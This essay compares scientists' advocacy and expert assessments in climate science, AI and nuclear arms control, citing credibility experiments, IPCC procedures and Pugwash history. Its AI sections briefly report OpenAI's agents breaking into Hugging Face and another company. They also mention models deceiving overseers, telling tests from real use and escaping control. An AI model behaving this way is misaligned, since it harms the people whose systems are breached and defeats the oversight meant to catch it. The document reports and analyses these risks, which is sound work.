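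Several climate researchers replied in the same journal. Van Eck, Messling and Hayhoe (2024) argued in *Challenging the neutrality myth in climate science and activism* that activism does not necessarily bias research, and that value-free science is neither possible nor desirable. They wanted scientists to discuss which values may properly affect what they tell the public. Anguelovski and colleagues (2025) complained in *The activism responsibility of climate scientists* that Büntgen had not defined "science" or "activism". They thought that working with civic groups made science more legitimate.

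A post on RealClimate (2024), a blog run by climate scientists, argued that people who dislike what a scientist advocates can attack the scientist for advocating at all, without having to defend their own values. That surely happens, but it does not answer Büntgen, who was objecting to advocacy on his own side of the argument.

Others consider silence a failure of duty. In a 2014 newspaper article, excerpted in RealClimate's *If you see something say something* (2014), the climate scientist Michael Mann recalled Schneider's view that one could be both a scientist and an advocate. *The biospheric emergency calls for scientists to change tactics* (Racimo and colleagues, 2022) recommends going as far as civil resistance, meaning peaceful law-breaking at the risk of arrest. *Actions speak louder than words* (Wyatt, Gardner and Thierry, 2024) cites a large survey in which 29 percent of scientists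 had engaged in climate advocacy, 23 percent had joined legal protests and 10 percent had taken part in civil disobedience.

Both sides claim to be protecting science. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, interviewed 47 climate scientists. Some feared that advocacy would invite charges of bias and abuse of authority, while others saw warning the public as a way to defend science's credibility. Researchers can test whether advocacy makes the public trust scientists less. Büntgen's other concern, that scientists who want a particular result will do worse research, is much harder to test, and the experiments on credibility do not address it.

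### What happens when people read about an activist scientist

The best-known experiment, published in 2017, came from John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University. According to one of them in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, they asked more than 1,200 American adults in 2014 to read the biography and one Facebook post of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. Each person saw one of six versions of the post, which ranged from reporting a finding to recommending a particular policy. Wilson's credibility fell in only one version, in which he recommended building more nuclear power plants. It did not fall when he recommended limiting emissions from coal plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not change. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the results in a commentary but warned, as *Public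 may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports, that they were not a "green light" to say or do anything.

In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) ran an experiment on protest with 2,856 Americans in October 2024. Each person read a newspaper article about a protest against offshore oil drilling, which was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In the article, an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, joined it or did not appear.

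Readers trusted environmental scientists in general about equally in all three cases. The data were about 38 times as likely if the scientist's involvement had no effect on that trust as if it had one. If anything, readers trusted the scientist himself more when he joined, but the evidence about his own credibility was weak, with a ratio of less than 2. His involvement also made readers no more opposed to drilling, no more supportive of the activists and no more willing to give part of a possible $100 prize to an environmental group.

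The scientist may not have made much of an impression. When Dablander and colleagues asked people to describe how the article portrayed the protest, only 29 percent of those whose version included him mentioned a scientist endorsing or joining it. No version described a scientist who stayed out of the protest, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have trusted him more for staying out.

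*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which each American participant read about two environmental scientists, one an activist and one not. In the first experiment, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave lectures and interviews. In the second, police had arrested the activist for blocking trains, while the other scientist taught and organized lectures.

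The table gives the effect of activism as *d*, the average rating for the activist minus the average for the other scientist, divided by the spread of individual answers. In the second experiment, for example, trust in the scientist's field averaged 5.13 out of 7 for the activist and 5.52 for the other scientist, with a spread of about 1.5 points, so *d* is about −0.25.

| What people rated | Rallies and letters (491 people) | Arrest at a blockade (636 people) |
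|---|---|---|
| The scientist's competence or expertise | −0.15 | −0.63 |
| The scientist's hypocrisy | +0.10 | +0.52 |
| Credibility of the scientist's findings | Not asked | −0.54 |
| Trust in the scientist's field | Not asked | −0.25 |
| Agreement with the message | −0.05 (could be chance) | Not asked |
| Intention to act on the issue | Not asked | −0.23 |

Ordinary activism therefore slightly hurt the scientist's standing and had no clear effect on how people received the message. Getting arrested did much more harm, some of it to colleagues who had not been arrested. People still rated the arrested scientist's findings 6.7 out of 10, well above the middle of the scale, compared with 8.2 for the teacher.

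These figures probably overstate the effect of activism alone. Participants read that the teacher gave "evidence-based information" to anyone who asked, which would raise ratings whatever the other scientist did. In the first experiment, the activist said there was no strong divide between research and activism, while the other scientist claimed to speak "as a neutral expert". An activist who kept the two roles apart, as Thürmer and colleagues recommend, might see a smaller drop in ratings. People who read about both scientists one after the other are also likely to compare them more than they would in everyday life.

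The different comparisons also help explain why the research disagrees. Thürmer and colleagues took their description of the arrested scientist from a 2024 experiment by Ronald Friedman, who had found that civil disobedience did not harm credibility among college students and made them more worried about climate change. Participants in the two studies rated the arrested scientist similarly, at 6.7 and 6.1. But Friedman compared this scientist only with others who were also speaking out, so he could not detect that a quiet scientist would have been rated higher.

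A campaign's effect depends on both its content and its audience's politics. In the 2026 experiments, activism did the most damage among people who trusted science less and did less for the environment, who are presumably the people campaigners most want to reach. Right-leaning people also reacted more strongly than left-leaning ones. Among people who didn't call themselves activists, trust in the field fell from 5.32 to 4.76 after they read about the arrested scientist, but it barely changed among self-described activists. Dablander and colleagues found a large gap between the parties on every question, but also strong evidence that the scientist's involvement did not widen the gap in trust in environmental scientists.

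### What the public says it wants

In surveys, more people want scientists to take part in politics than to stay out. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023 and found that 54 percent supported advocacy by scientists and 20 percent opposed it. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. People rated scientists' competence (4.02) higher than their integrity (3.58) or their openness to other people's views (3.33). In a separate American survey, 51 percent thought scientists should take an active part in policy debates. The share was 67 percent among Democrats and 35 percent among Republicans.

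A 2021 study by Viktoria Cologna and others found that most climate scientists and most German and American citizens supported policy advocacy by climate researchers, with stronger support among the scientists. Surveys may exaggerate scientists' support, however. In one international survey that found little tension between science and activism, about half of the climate scientists who responded already belonged to an activist group.

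### Costs that trust surveys can miss

A small change in average trust can hide a serious political problem. Suppose that after a campaign, 70 of every 100 people trust scientists 0.2 points more and the other 30 trust them 0.4 points less. The average rises by 0.02 points, and a researcher would probably report no effect. But if those 30 people all support one party, and that party controls the committee that sets research budgets, the field's funding may be at risk. The March for Science in 2017, when scientists and their supporters rallied in many cities, had a similar effect. Surveys just before and after the march found that liberals' attitudes towards scientists had improved and conservatives' had worsened.

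According to Scimex's *Distrust in climate scientists comes from a minority*, a 2024 review by Cologna and colleagues concluded that most people worldwide trust climate scientists but that a sceptical minority, such as American conservatives, can contribute to inaction on climate change. A field's funding depends less on the average citizen's opinion than on a few officials, who may respond to that minority.

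Examples of retaliation against individual scientists are easy to find. In 2015 the climate scientist Jagadish Shukla and 19 colleagues wrote to President Obama, asking for a racketeering investigation of companies that had misled the public about climate change. Within weeks the Republican chairman of the House science committee opened an inquiry into Shukla's institute, which depended almost entirely on federal grants. In December 2022 Rose Abramoff and another scientist unfurled a protest banner at a large geophysics conference. The organizers expelled them from the meeting, and the government laboratory where Abramoff worked dismissed her the next month. Experiments that ask strangers to rate a scientist do not measure this kind of retaliation.

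It is harder to say whether campaigning brings punishment on a whole field. The American cuts of 2025 fell on researchers who were writing an official climate assessment, so keeping to an official role did not protect them. In some cases the attack came before the campaigning. EHN's *Scientists are embracing activism as climate threats mount and public trust erodes* reports that many researchers who had been reluctant to appear political came to see activism as a moral obligation after the layoffs. Earlier campaigns may have helped make climate science a partisan target, but oil companies and politicians would have had reasons to oppose its findings even if Hansen had never campaigned.

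In most of the 68 countries, Cologna and colleagues found no credible evidence that political orientation was related to trust in scientists, and in some countries people on the right trusted scientists more than people on the left did. They suggest that the attitudes of party leaders may explain these differences better than voters' own politics. Columbia Public Health's *Global Study Finds Trust of Climate Scientists Split Across Political Spectrum* reports that the left-right gap in trust of climate scientists is widest in wealthy democracies and English-speaking countries. If party leaders do shape trust, a scientist's choice to stay neutral may have little effect on it. Testing this would require comparing countries with similar politics but different amounts of campaigning by scientists.

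### Open letters about AI

AI researchers have campaigned mostly through open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, and Elon Musk, who founded his own AI company that year. No major developer announced a pause. A one-sentence statement about extinction followed in May. It recommended no policy beyond treating the risk as a priority, which probably made it easier for company heads to sign. In Pielke's terms, the first letter was issue advocacy and the second was closer to a scientific warning, although calling something a priority still involves a judgment about values.

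Employees of AI companies could lose money by speaking out. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, asked AI companies not to punish staff who raised concerns about risk. Until shortly before then, departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements not to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned, which could make up most of their savings.

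"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, was a much larger effort, and some of the signatories ran the companies concerned. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), all 1,134 signatories at that point worked for companies building the most advanced models. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. By early August there were 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

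The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). These tools would make it possible to slow development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but the signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their request was more modest than the 2023 call for a pause, and it left open when slowing down would be justified, so people who disagree about how dangerous current systems are could all support it.

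The timing also helped. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also said that the world might at some point need to do so, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its employees were therefore asking for something their employer already supported, and ran less risk than the people who had signed anonymously in 2024.

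The letter's appeal to government also makes sense as a response to competition. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Each still has a reason to keep going whatever its rival does, because it can gain ground if the rival slows and would lose ground by slowing if the rival doesn't. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement that binds both companies would solve the problem, but neither can impose one on the other.

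Climate scientists rarely work for oil companies, but everyone who signed "Pacing the Frontier" at its launch worked for a company that builds the AI systems it concerned. They know things that outsiders do not, and they argued for a power to restrict their own employers. But a warning that a product may soon be dangerously powerful also advertises the product, and established companies may cope with government controls more easily than newcomers. The letter alone does not show which motives mattered, and they probably varied among the more than a thousand signatories.

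*The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports an experiment on scientific disagreements in which people trusted a scientist slightly more when the person disputing the claim had a vested interest (*d* = 0.15). Whether that person was an expert on the subject mattered more (*d* = 0.39). Only participants with greater scientific literacy took much notice of either. If the same holds for AI, the signatories' expertise would help them more than their jobs would hurt them. However, the charge of hypocrisy could harm them more than it harmed the climate activists in the experiments, because the signatories are still building the technology they want governments to be able to slow.

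Dror Walter, Yotam Ophir and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists as a whole, largely because they feared unintended consequences, but that opinions of AI scientists were less divided by party. Conservatives who would ignore a warning from climate scientists might therefore listen to one from AI scientists. But such a warning might also confirm the public's doubts about AI scientists, since they helped to create the danger. In experiments published the same year, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about AI's existential risks made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms such as bias. The experiments did not measure trust in the scientists who raise these concerns.

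AI companies have also faced political retaliation. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand employees of these two Anthropic rivals urged their employers to resist similar pressure. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were asking the same government to help them build the means of slowing AI development.

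## Official scientific assessments and the risks they leave out

Pielke thought expert groups could act as honest brokers better than individual scientists. The best-known attempt at this is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which does no research of its own. Every five to seven years, hundreds of scientists review the published work on climate change, and governments agree on a summary. According to Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), the panel's findings contributed to the 1.5°C goal in the Paris Agreement, and international courts have cited them.

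A consensus assessment of this kind gives a field more standing than any conference can, because a government that has approved a finding cannot easily dismiss it as fringe. Reaching agreement also means leaving out some of what scientists think, and several researchers argue that too much has been left out about unlikely but very severe outcomes.

### How the IPCC writes a report

The rules, which the IPCC (2013) has amended several times, divide the work into stages:

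1. Experts at a scoping meeting draft an outline. Governments decide whether to go ahead and settle the outline, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organizations, such as universities, nominate authors. An elected group called the Bureau chooses among them, aiming for a range of views, regions and experience.
3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment on it.
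4. Governments and experts comment on a second draft for at least another eight weeks.
5. Governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. They only "accept" the full report, which means that they have not discussed each line.

Nominating authors gives countries a stake in the result, because their own experts help write it. A government can't keep a scientist out just by not nominating them, since the Bureau may also pick people nobody nominated. The authors are volunteers, so it is hard to accuse them of writing for money, but only people whose employers can spare them are able to serve. More than 660 scientists from 90 countries are writing the main reports of the current, seventh round. A record 42 percent of them work at institutions in the global south, according to Eco-Business' *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*.

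Authors rely mainly on peer-reviewed work. This keeps out cranks' claims and the authors' own hunches, but it also makes it hard to include a danger that nobody has studied. Authors are supposed to describe "disparate views" that have significant scientific or technical support. A worry with three speculative papers behind it may not qualify, and more papers may never appear if funders and journals have neglected the subject.

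The review stages catch errors, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can check how the authors dealt with an objection. But a strong claim has to get past many more critics than a vague one, which gives authors some reason to be vague.

The final stage, when governments approve the summary, is the most political. According to *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on these sessions, the summary is the IPCC's most circulated product, and its sentences are repeated in ministers' speeches and news coverage. In 2023 delegates spent a week going through the summary that concluded the sixth assessment. The United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that weakened its message, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. In 2014 governments reviewing a summary on cutting emissions removed figures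 that grouped countries' emissions by income, but the figures stayed in the longer report.

Scientists check that the summary agrees with their chapters, so a delegation can more easily delete a true statement than insert a false one. But even after governments have accepted the full report, its authors may change it where necessary to match the summary, provided they list the changes in writing.

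### What "likely" means

IPCC authors express certainty in fixed terms on two scales, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) described in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. Likelihood is a probability, with "very likely" meaning at least 90 percent, "likely" at least 66 percent, "unlikely" at most 33 percent and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1 percent.

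The terms let officials compare findings from different chapters and make it harder for authors to be vague by using words like "possible". Mastrandrea and colleagues encouraged authors to report the tails, or improbable ends, of a distribution, because risk depends on the size of a harm as well as its probability. They also warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that authors write down their own estimates before any discussion. But they wanted authors to present low-confidence findings only in "areas of major concern" and to explain why they had included them.

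A "likely" range can therefore mislead someone planning for the worst. In the fifth assessment, the likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 went up to just under a metre with the highest emissions. John Church and his co-authors on the sea-level chapter had to explain in a 2013 letter to *Science* that this was not a worst case. There could be up to a one-in-three chance that the rise would fall outside the range. Someone building a flood barrier needs to know about the one-in-a-hundred case, which Church and his colleagues didn't think they had the evidence to estimate.

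The sixth assessment handled this better. Its 2021 summary of the physical science stated, with low confidence, that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. Governments approved that line, so the procedure does not always remove extremes. The statement was based on a specific physical mechanism, the collapse of ice sheets, and years of papers about it.

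### The seventh assessment without a timetable or the United States

The seventh assessment is supposed to have three main reports, on the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to cut emissions. Since 2024 governments have been unable to agree when to publish them. The European Union and small island states want all three before November 2028, when countries will review their progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Kenya and China have asked for more time.

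In October 2026 the panel's chair, Jim Skea, suspended a meeting in Addis Ababa after governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timetable for the reports. He had warned that the reports could be ready for the 2028 review only if governments settled the dates by the end of the year, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four timetables still under consideration, with completion dates for the last report ranging from September 2028 to July 2029.

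Governments met again online in early December but agreed only on a budget for 2027, putting off talks on the timeline for the seventh assessment report until a meeting in Singapore in March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science work, as calling the panel's announcement of this result "optimistic" and even "misleading". Drafting has continued despite the delay. EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC authors meet for Second Lead Author Meeting of Working Group I* reports that experts reviewed the first draft of Vautard's report between August and October.

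Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, told Reuters that some countries were using the debate as a "stalling tactic". Russia's economy ministry replied that tying the reports to United Nations negotiations threatened the panel's independence. Developing countries have a reasonable complaint about the workload, and oil producers have an obvious interest in delay. Because the panel decides by consensus, an objection made for either reason can stop a decision.

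On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The panel has no formal procedure for leaving, so withdrawal means not taking part and not contributing money, which the administration had begun to do in 2025. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal, the United States has provided around 30 percent of all voluntary contributions to the panel. NASA had also ended its contract for the staff who supported the working group on cutting emissions.

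American scientists found another way to take part in the IPCC. Universities that already had observer status formed an alliance and nominated more than 280 people in April 2025, according to AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* (2026). Carbon Brief counted 55 authors at American institutions. But the federal government will have no say in the wording of the summaries. Its absence removes one of the delegations that weakened the 2023 text, but also makes it easier for a future American official to say that the country never agreed to the result.

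### The case that assessments are too cautious

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate Change Prediction*, argued that climate scientists, whose critics often accuse them of alarmism, more usually err by understating change. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". In one comparison they discussed, satellites showed the sea rising 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate had been less than 2. They also described how assessments dealt with the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. The 2007 report's figures for sea-level rise left out rapid changes in the flow of ice, because its authors did not think they understood these well enough to quantify them.

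Brysse and colleagues thought the cause was scientists' own values. Researchers admire restraint and distrust emotion, so they lose more standing for a dramatic claim that turns out to be wrong than for a cautious one that does. If so, the bias is present before any government delegate edits the text.

Their "least drama" argument seems to fit predictions about ice and sea level better than predictions about temperature. A 2020 paper by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 older projections of global temperature with what happened afterwards. Ten matched the observations, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for the difference between the emissions that modellers had assumed and the actual ones, so the projections did not generally understate warming. The IPCC's most notorious mistake was a large overstatement, a 2007 claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. It helped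 to prompt an outside review, whose recommendations Mastrandrea and colleagues were partly answering.

*Betting on the Best Case* (2021), by Florian Jehn and colleagues, compared how often the text of IPCC reports mentioned different levels of warming with how likely each level was. The reports mentioned warming of 1.5°C and 2°C far more often than its likelihood would justify, and warming of 3°C or more far less often. A second paper in 2022 found that the reports' focus had shifted towards lower temperatures over time.

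Some of the emphasis on lower levels of warming has an innocent explanation. Governments chose 1.5°C and 2°C as targets and asked the IPCC for a special report on the first, and any world that reaches 4°C passes through 2°C on the way. The likelihood of each level of warming also depends on a guess about future emissions. But governments' requests are one way the process selects its subjects, so the explanation partly confirms the complaint.

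*Climate Endgame* (2022), by Luke Kemp and colleagues, asked whether climate change could cause mass extinctions or mass deaths, how it might set off wars, financial crises or political breakdown, and how researchers could combine the evidence into an "integrated catastrophe assessment". Kemp and his colleagues wanted the IPCC to write a special report on the subject. The only special report in the panel's seventh assessment will instead be about cities, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026). When governments approved the outlines of the main reports in 2025, they also put off a decision on a proposed expert meeting about high-impact events and tipping points, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements*.

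### The highest-emission scenario

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied to Kemp's group that researchers had both overstated and understated catastrophic risks. They pointed to a scenario called RCP8.5, in which greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. Thousands of studies have used it, often to represent what would happen without new climate policies.

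Hausfather and Glen Peters had made a similar complaint in *Nature* in 2020. RCP8.5 leads to nearly 5°C of warming by 2100, but it assumes people will be burning about five times as much coal by then, and Hausfather and Peters thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C. They asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one, partly because doing so makes cutting emissions seem harder than it is. They wanted to keep the scenario, which is still useful for testing how the climate responds to a large increase in greenhouse gases. The sixth assessment later judged the likelihood of such high emissions to be low, and modellers have planned for the highest scenario in the seventh to have lower emissions.

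Others defended RCP8.5. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues found in 2020 that its cumulative emissions up to that year were within 1 percent of the actual total. But 15 years of agreement is weak evidence about coal use in 2090, because the scenarios had barely begun to diverge by 2020.

It may seem that if researchers use an extreme scenario too often, they can't also be neglecting extreme outcomes. But emissions are only the first step. Let C be the concentration of carbon dioxide, in parts per million, and S the climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms when the concentration doubles. Then, counting carbon dioxide alone,

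long-run warming ≈ S × log₂(C/280),

where 280 is the level before industry. The sixth assessment's best estimate of S was 3°C, and its "very likely" range ran from 2°C to 5°C.

| Concentration in 2100 | Warming if S = 3°C | Warming if S = 5°C |
|---|---|---|
| About 600 (middling emissions) | 3.3°C | 5.5°C |
| About 940 (RCP8.5) | 5.2°C | 8.7°C |

Moderate emissions with high climate sensitivity produce slightly more warming than RCP8.5, the highest-emissions scenario, with average sensitivity. If researchers always combine the highest emissions with the best estimate of sensitivity, they will run thousands of studies of a hot world but seldom examine moderate emissions with high sensitivity, which is the more likely way to reach it.

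What happens after the warming matters more for Kemp's questions. Researchers can run a crop model on an extreme scenario, RCP8.5, and calculate the average fall in wheat yields without examining what would happen if several regions lost their harvests in the same year, or what their governments would then do. RCP8.5 is popular for such studies because its large signal stands out from natural variation and the data are already available to download. Jehn's count may also have missed some of these papers' results, since an IPCC chapter can describe damage "under RCP8.5" without mentioning a temperature.

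So Hausfather and Peters can be right about the scenario while Kemp is right about the outcomes. The remaining disagreement with Burgess and colleagues is about how likely the catastrophes are and whether more attention to them would do good, which text counts can't settle.

### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley summit in 2023, governments agreed to support a scientific report on the most advanced AI systems and asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The British government provides the secretariat.

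About 100 experts contributed to each full report. About 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, nominated members of an advisory panel. The panel commented on drafts, but no government approved the text line by line, and Bengio wrote in 2025 that the experts had full discretion over the content. The reports can therefore come out every year, while the IPCC has spent almost three years arguing about dates. But governments have made no commitments by taking part.

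*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists writers and advisers who disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell have warned for years that people could lose control of AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is better understood as a normal technology that will spread slowly.

The 2025 report defined loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It described broad agreement that current systems could not cause this, but experts disagreed about the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but considered it worth attention because the harm could be so great. The report separated the abilities a system would need, such as deceiving its overseers,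 from whether it would use them.

The 2026 report again judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, but added that they were improving at relevant ones, such as working without supervision. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a test might miss a dangerous ability. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI regained control of them, so the breach did not meet the report's definition of loss of control, but the yearly report was already missing the most important evidence on that risk.

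An IPCC-style process would probably have treated loss of control more harshly. Because evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors following the climate rules would give it no likelihood, and a single sceptical delegation could try to cut the entry from the summary. This would harm AI safety more than it harms climate science, because AI safety began with a worry about an extreme and uncertain outcome. Climate scientists began with a worry about the central forecast, that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and the neglected part is the extreme end of that forecast.

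The 2025 report describes three opinions but doesn't say how many experts hold each one. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and found that between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The response rate was low, and people who worry about the subject may have been more likely to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to calculate them from. That is a good reason not to present an average as a measurement, but a weaker reason to leave out how opinion divides, because a policymaker might act differently if one expert in fifty expected disaster than if one in three did.

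Other criticism has concerned tone, scope and standing. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's representative, recorded a dissent in the 2024 interim report because he thought its language made humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. The 2025 report had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 report concentrated on risks from the most advanced systems and had no separate sections on those subjects, so a reader worried about unfair decisions by ordinary software would find less in it. A report's scope can exclude a problem as effectively as edits to its summary, and people are less likely to notice.

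*TIME* reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the new edition. In 2024, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford suggested that no single body could be fast, independent and politically representative at once. They proposed that the United Nations assess AI in general and that a separate, independent assessment cover advanced risks. Something close to that arrangement now exists, since the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, over American opposition.

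## Nuclear risk: from protesting physicists to arms-control experts

Physicists got a hearing about nuclear weapons without a consensus report because some of them had built the bomb. In December 1945 veterans of the atomic project in Chicago, among them the chemist Eugene Rabinowitch, started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to explain the new weapons to the public. Others went to Washington and successfully lobbied against a bill that would have left the armed forces with a large say over atomic research. A 1946 law put the work under a civilian commission instead. Their larger campaign, for international control, failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections or on who should give up what first.

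Their influence also depended on the government's goodwill. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, chaired the committee that advised in 1949 against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954, after hearings that dealt at length with this advice, the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his security clearance.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell appealed to the public instead. In July 1955 he released a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Ten of its eleven signatories won Nobel Prizes, before or after signing. All eleven asked governments to renounce war itself. They thought a ban on nuclear weapons would help, but that countries at war would soon start building them again.

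### What Pugwash did

The signatories also wanted scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, paid for the first conference, which brought 22 scientists to his home village of Pugwash in July 1957 (Kraft and Sachse, 2020). Participants came as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and mostly spoke off the record. British Pugwash (2025) credits this approach with opening channels to the highest levels of government.

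The conferences were always short of money. Eaton was friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, which gave anticommunists a reason to attack the conferences. The scientists distanced themselves from him and then struggled to replace his money. In 1963 the American group wanted $50,000 a year, but it usually got about half that until the Ford Foundation began to help in the mid-1960s.

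At the 1962 Pugwash meeting in London, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismometers that could detect underground nuclear tests without many foreign inspectors. Khrushchev offered to accept a few of the seismometers, but the two governments still disagreed about inspections. Their 1963 treaty therefore banned tests everywhere except underground, where they were hardest to detect. Participants in the negotiations gave Pugwash some of the credit for the treaty. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both countries carried out most of their tests after signing it.

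Historians have trouble saying how much the Pugwash conferences achieved. Rubinson (2019) explains in *Pugwash literature review* that the meetings were private and that the organization was complicated and kept no central archive. In *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, Christiansen and Simonen (2025) call its impact on world politics modest and its reputation significant. The best evidence of influence concerns missile defence, and it depends on an idea that came from outside Pugwash.

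### Arms control as a technical subject

Around 1960 a group of economists, physicists and strategists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, narrowed the worry about nuclear war to the problem of arms control. The journal *Daedalus* devoted its autumn 1960 issue to the subject. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin described arms control as military cooperation between possible enemies to make war less likely, make it less destructive if it came, and reduce the cost of preparing for it. None of these aims required a country to disarm. Schelling and Halperin accepted that some agreements might mean having more weapons of a safer kind, such as missiles that an enemy could not destroy on the ground.

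This made it easier for economists and engineers to contribute. A plea to renounce war gave them little to work on, but they could calculate whether a particular missile made a surprise attack more tempting. Officials also had something to negotiate short of giving up their weapons. Jerome Wiesner, a contributor to the *Daedalus* issue, became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, the year Kennedy set up the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

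Grants then helped establish the subject in universities. In the 1970s the Ford Foundation, under Kennedy's former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, paid for centres at Harvard, Stanford and several other universities. Paul Doty, a biochemist who had met Soviet scientists through Pugwash, ran the Harvard centre, which started the journal *International Security* in 1976. Carl Robichaud, who made nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation, told Open Philanthropy in 2014 that philanthropy had also supported the university and think-tank research behind the theory of deterrence.

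### The argument against missile defences

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) shoots down incoming missiles. American scientists came to think that such defences made war more likely, even though they seem purely protective. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose each country has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 80 percent of the victim's weapons. The victim can still retaliate with 200, which is enough to deter the attack. If the attacker has a defence that can stop 150 warheads, only 50 get through, and the attacker may think it could survive that. The same defence would be of little use to the victim, since 850 of the attacker's 1,000 warheads would get past it. So the defence mainly helps whoever strikes first, which gives each side a reason to attack before the other does in a crisis.

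The victim could restore its deterrent by building more weapons. To land 200 warheads against a defence that can stop 150, it would need 350 to survive the attack. If the attack still destroyed 80 percent of its warheads, it would have to start with 1,750, so the defence gives it a reason to build 750 more.

Soviet leaders did not at first accept the American experts' argument against missile defences. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that defence was moral and offence was not. Five years later the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites, and they soon cut that to one. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the argument from the American experts to their government, then to the Soviet Union and into the treaty. No leader had ever fought a nuclear war against another nuclear power, so leaders' expectations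 depended heavily on the experts' models. Adler also found that the experts were divided into several factions, which agreed on enough to unite against their opponents.

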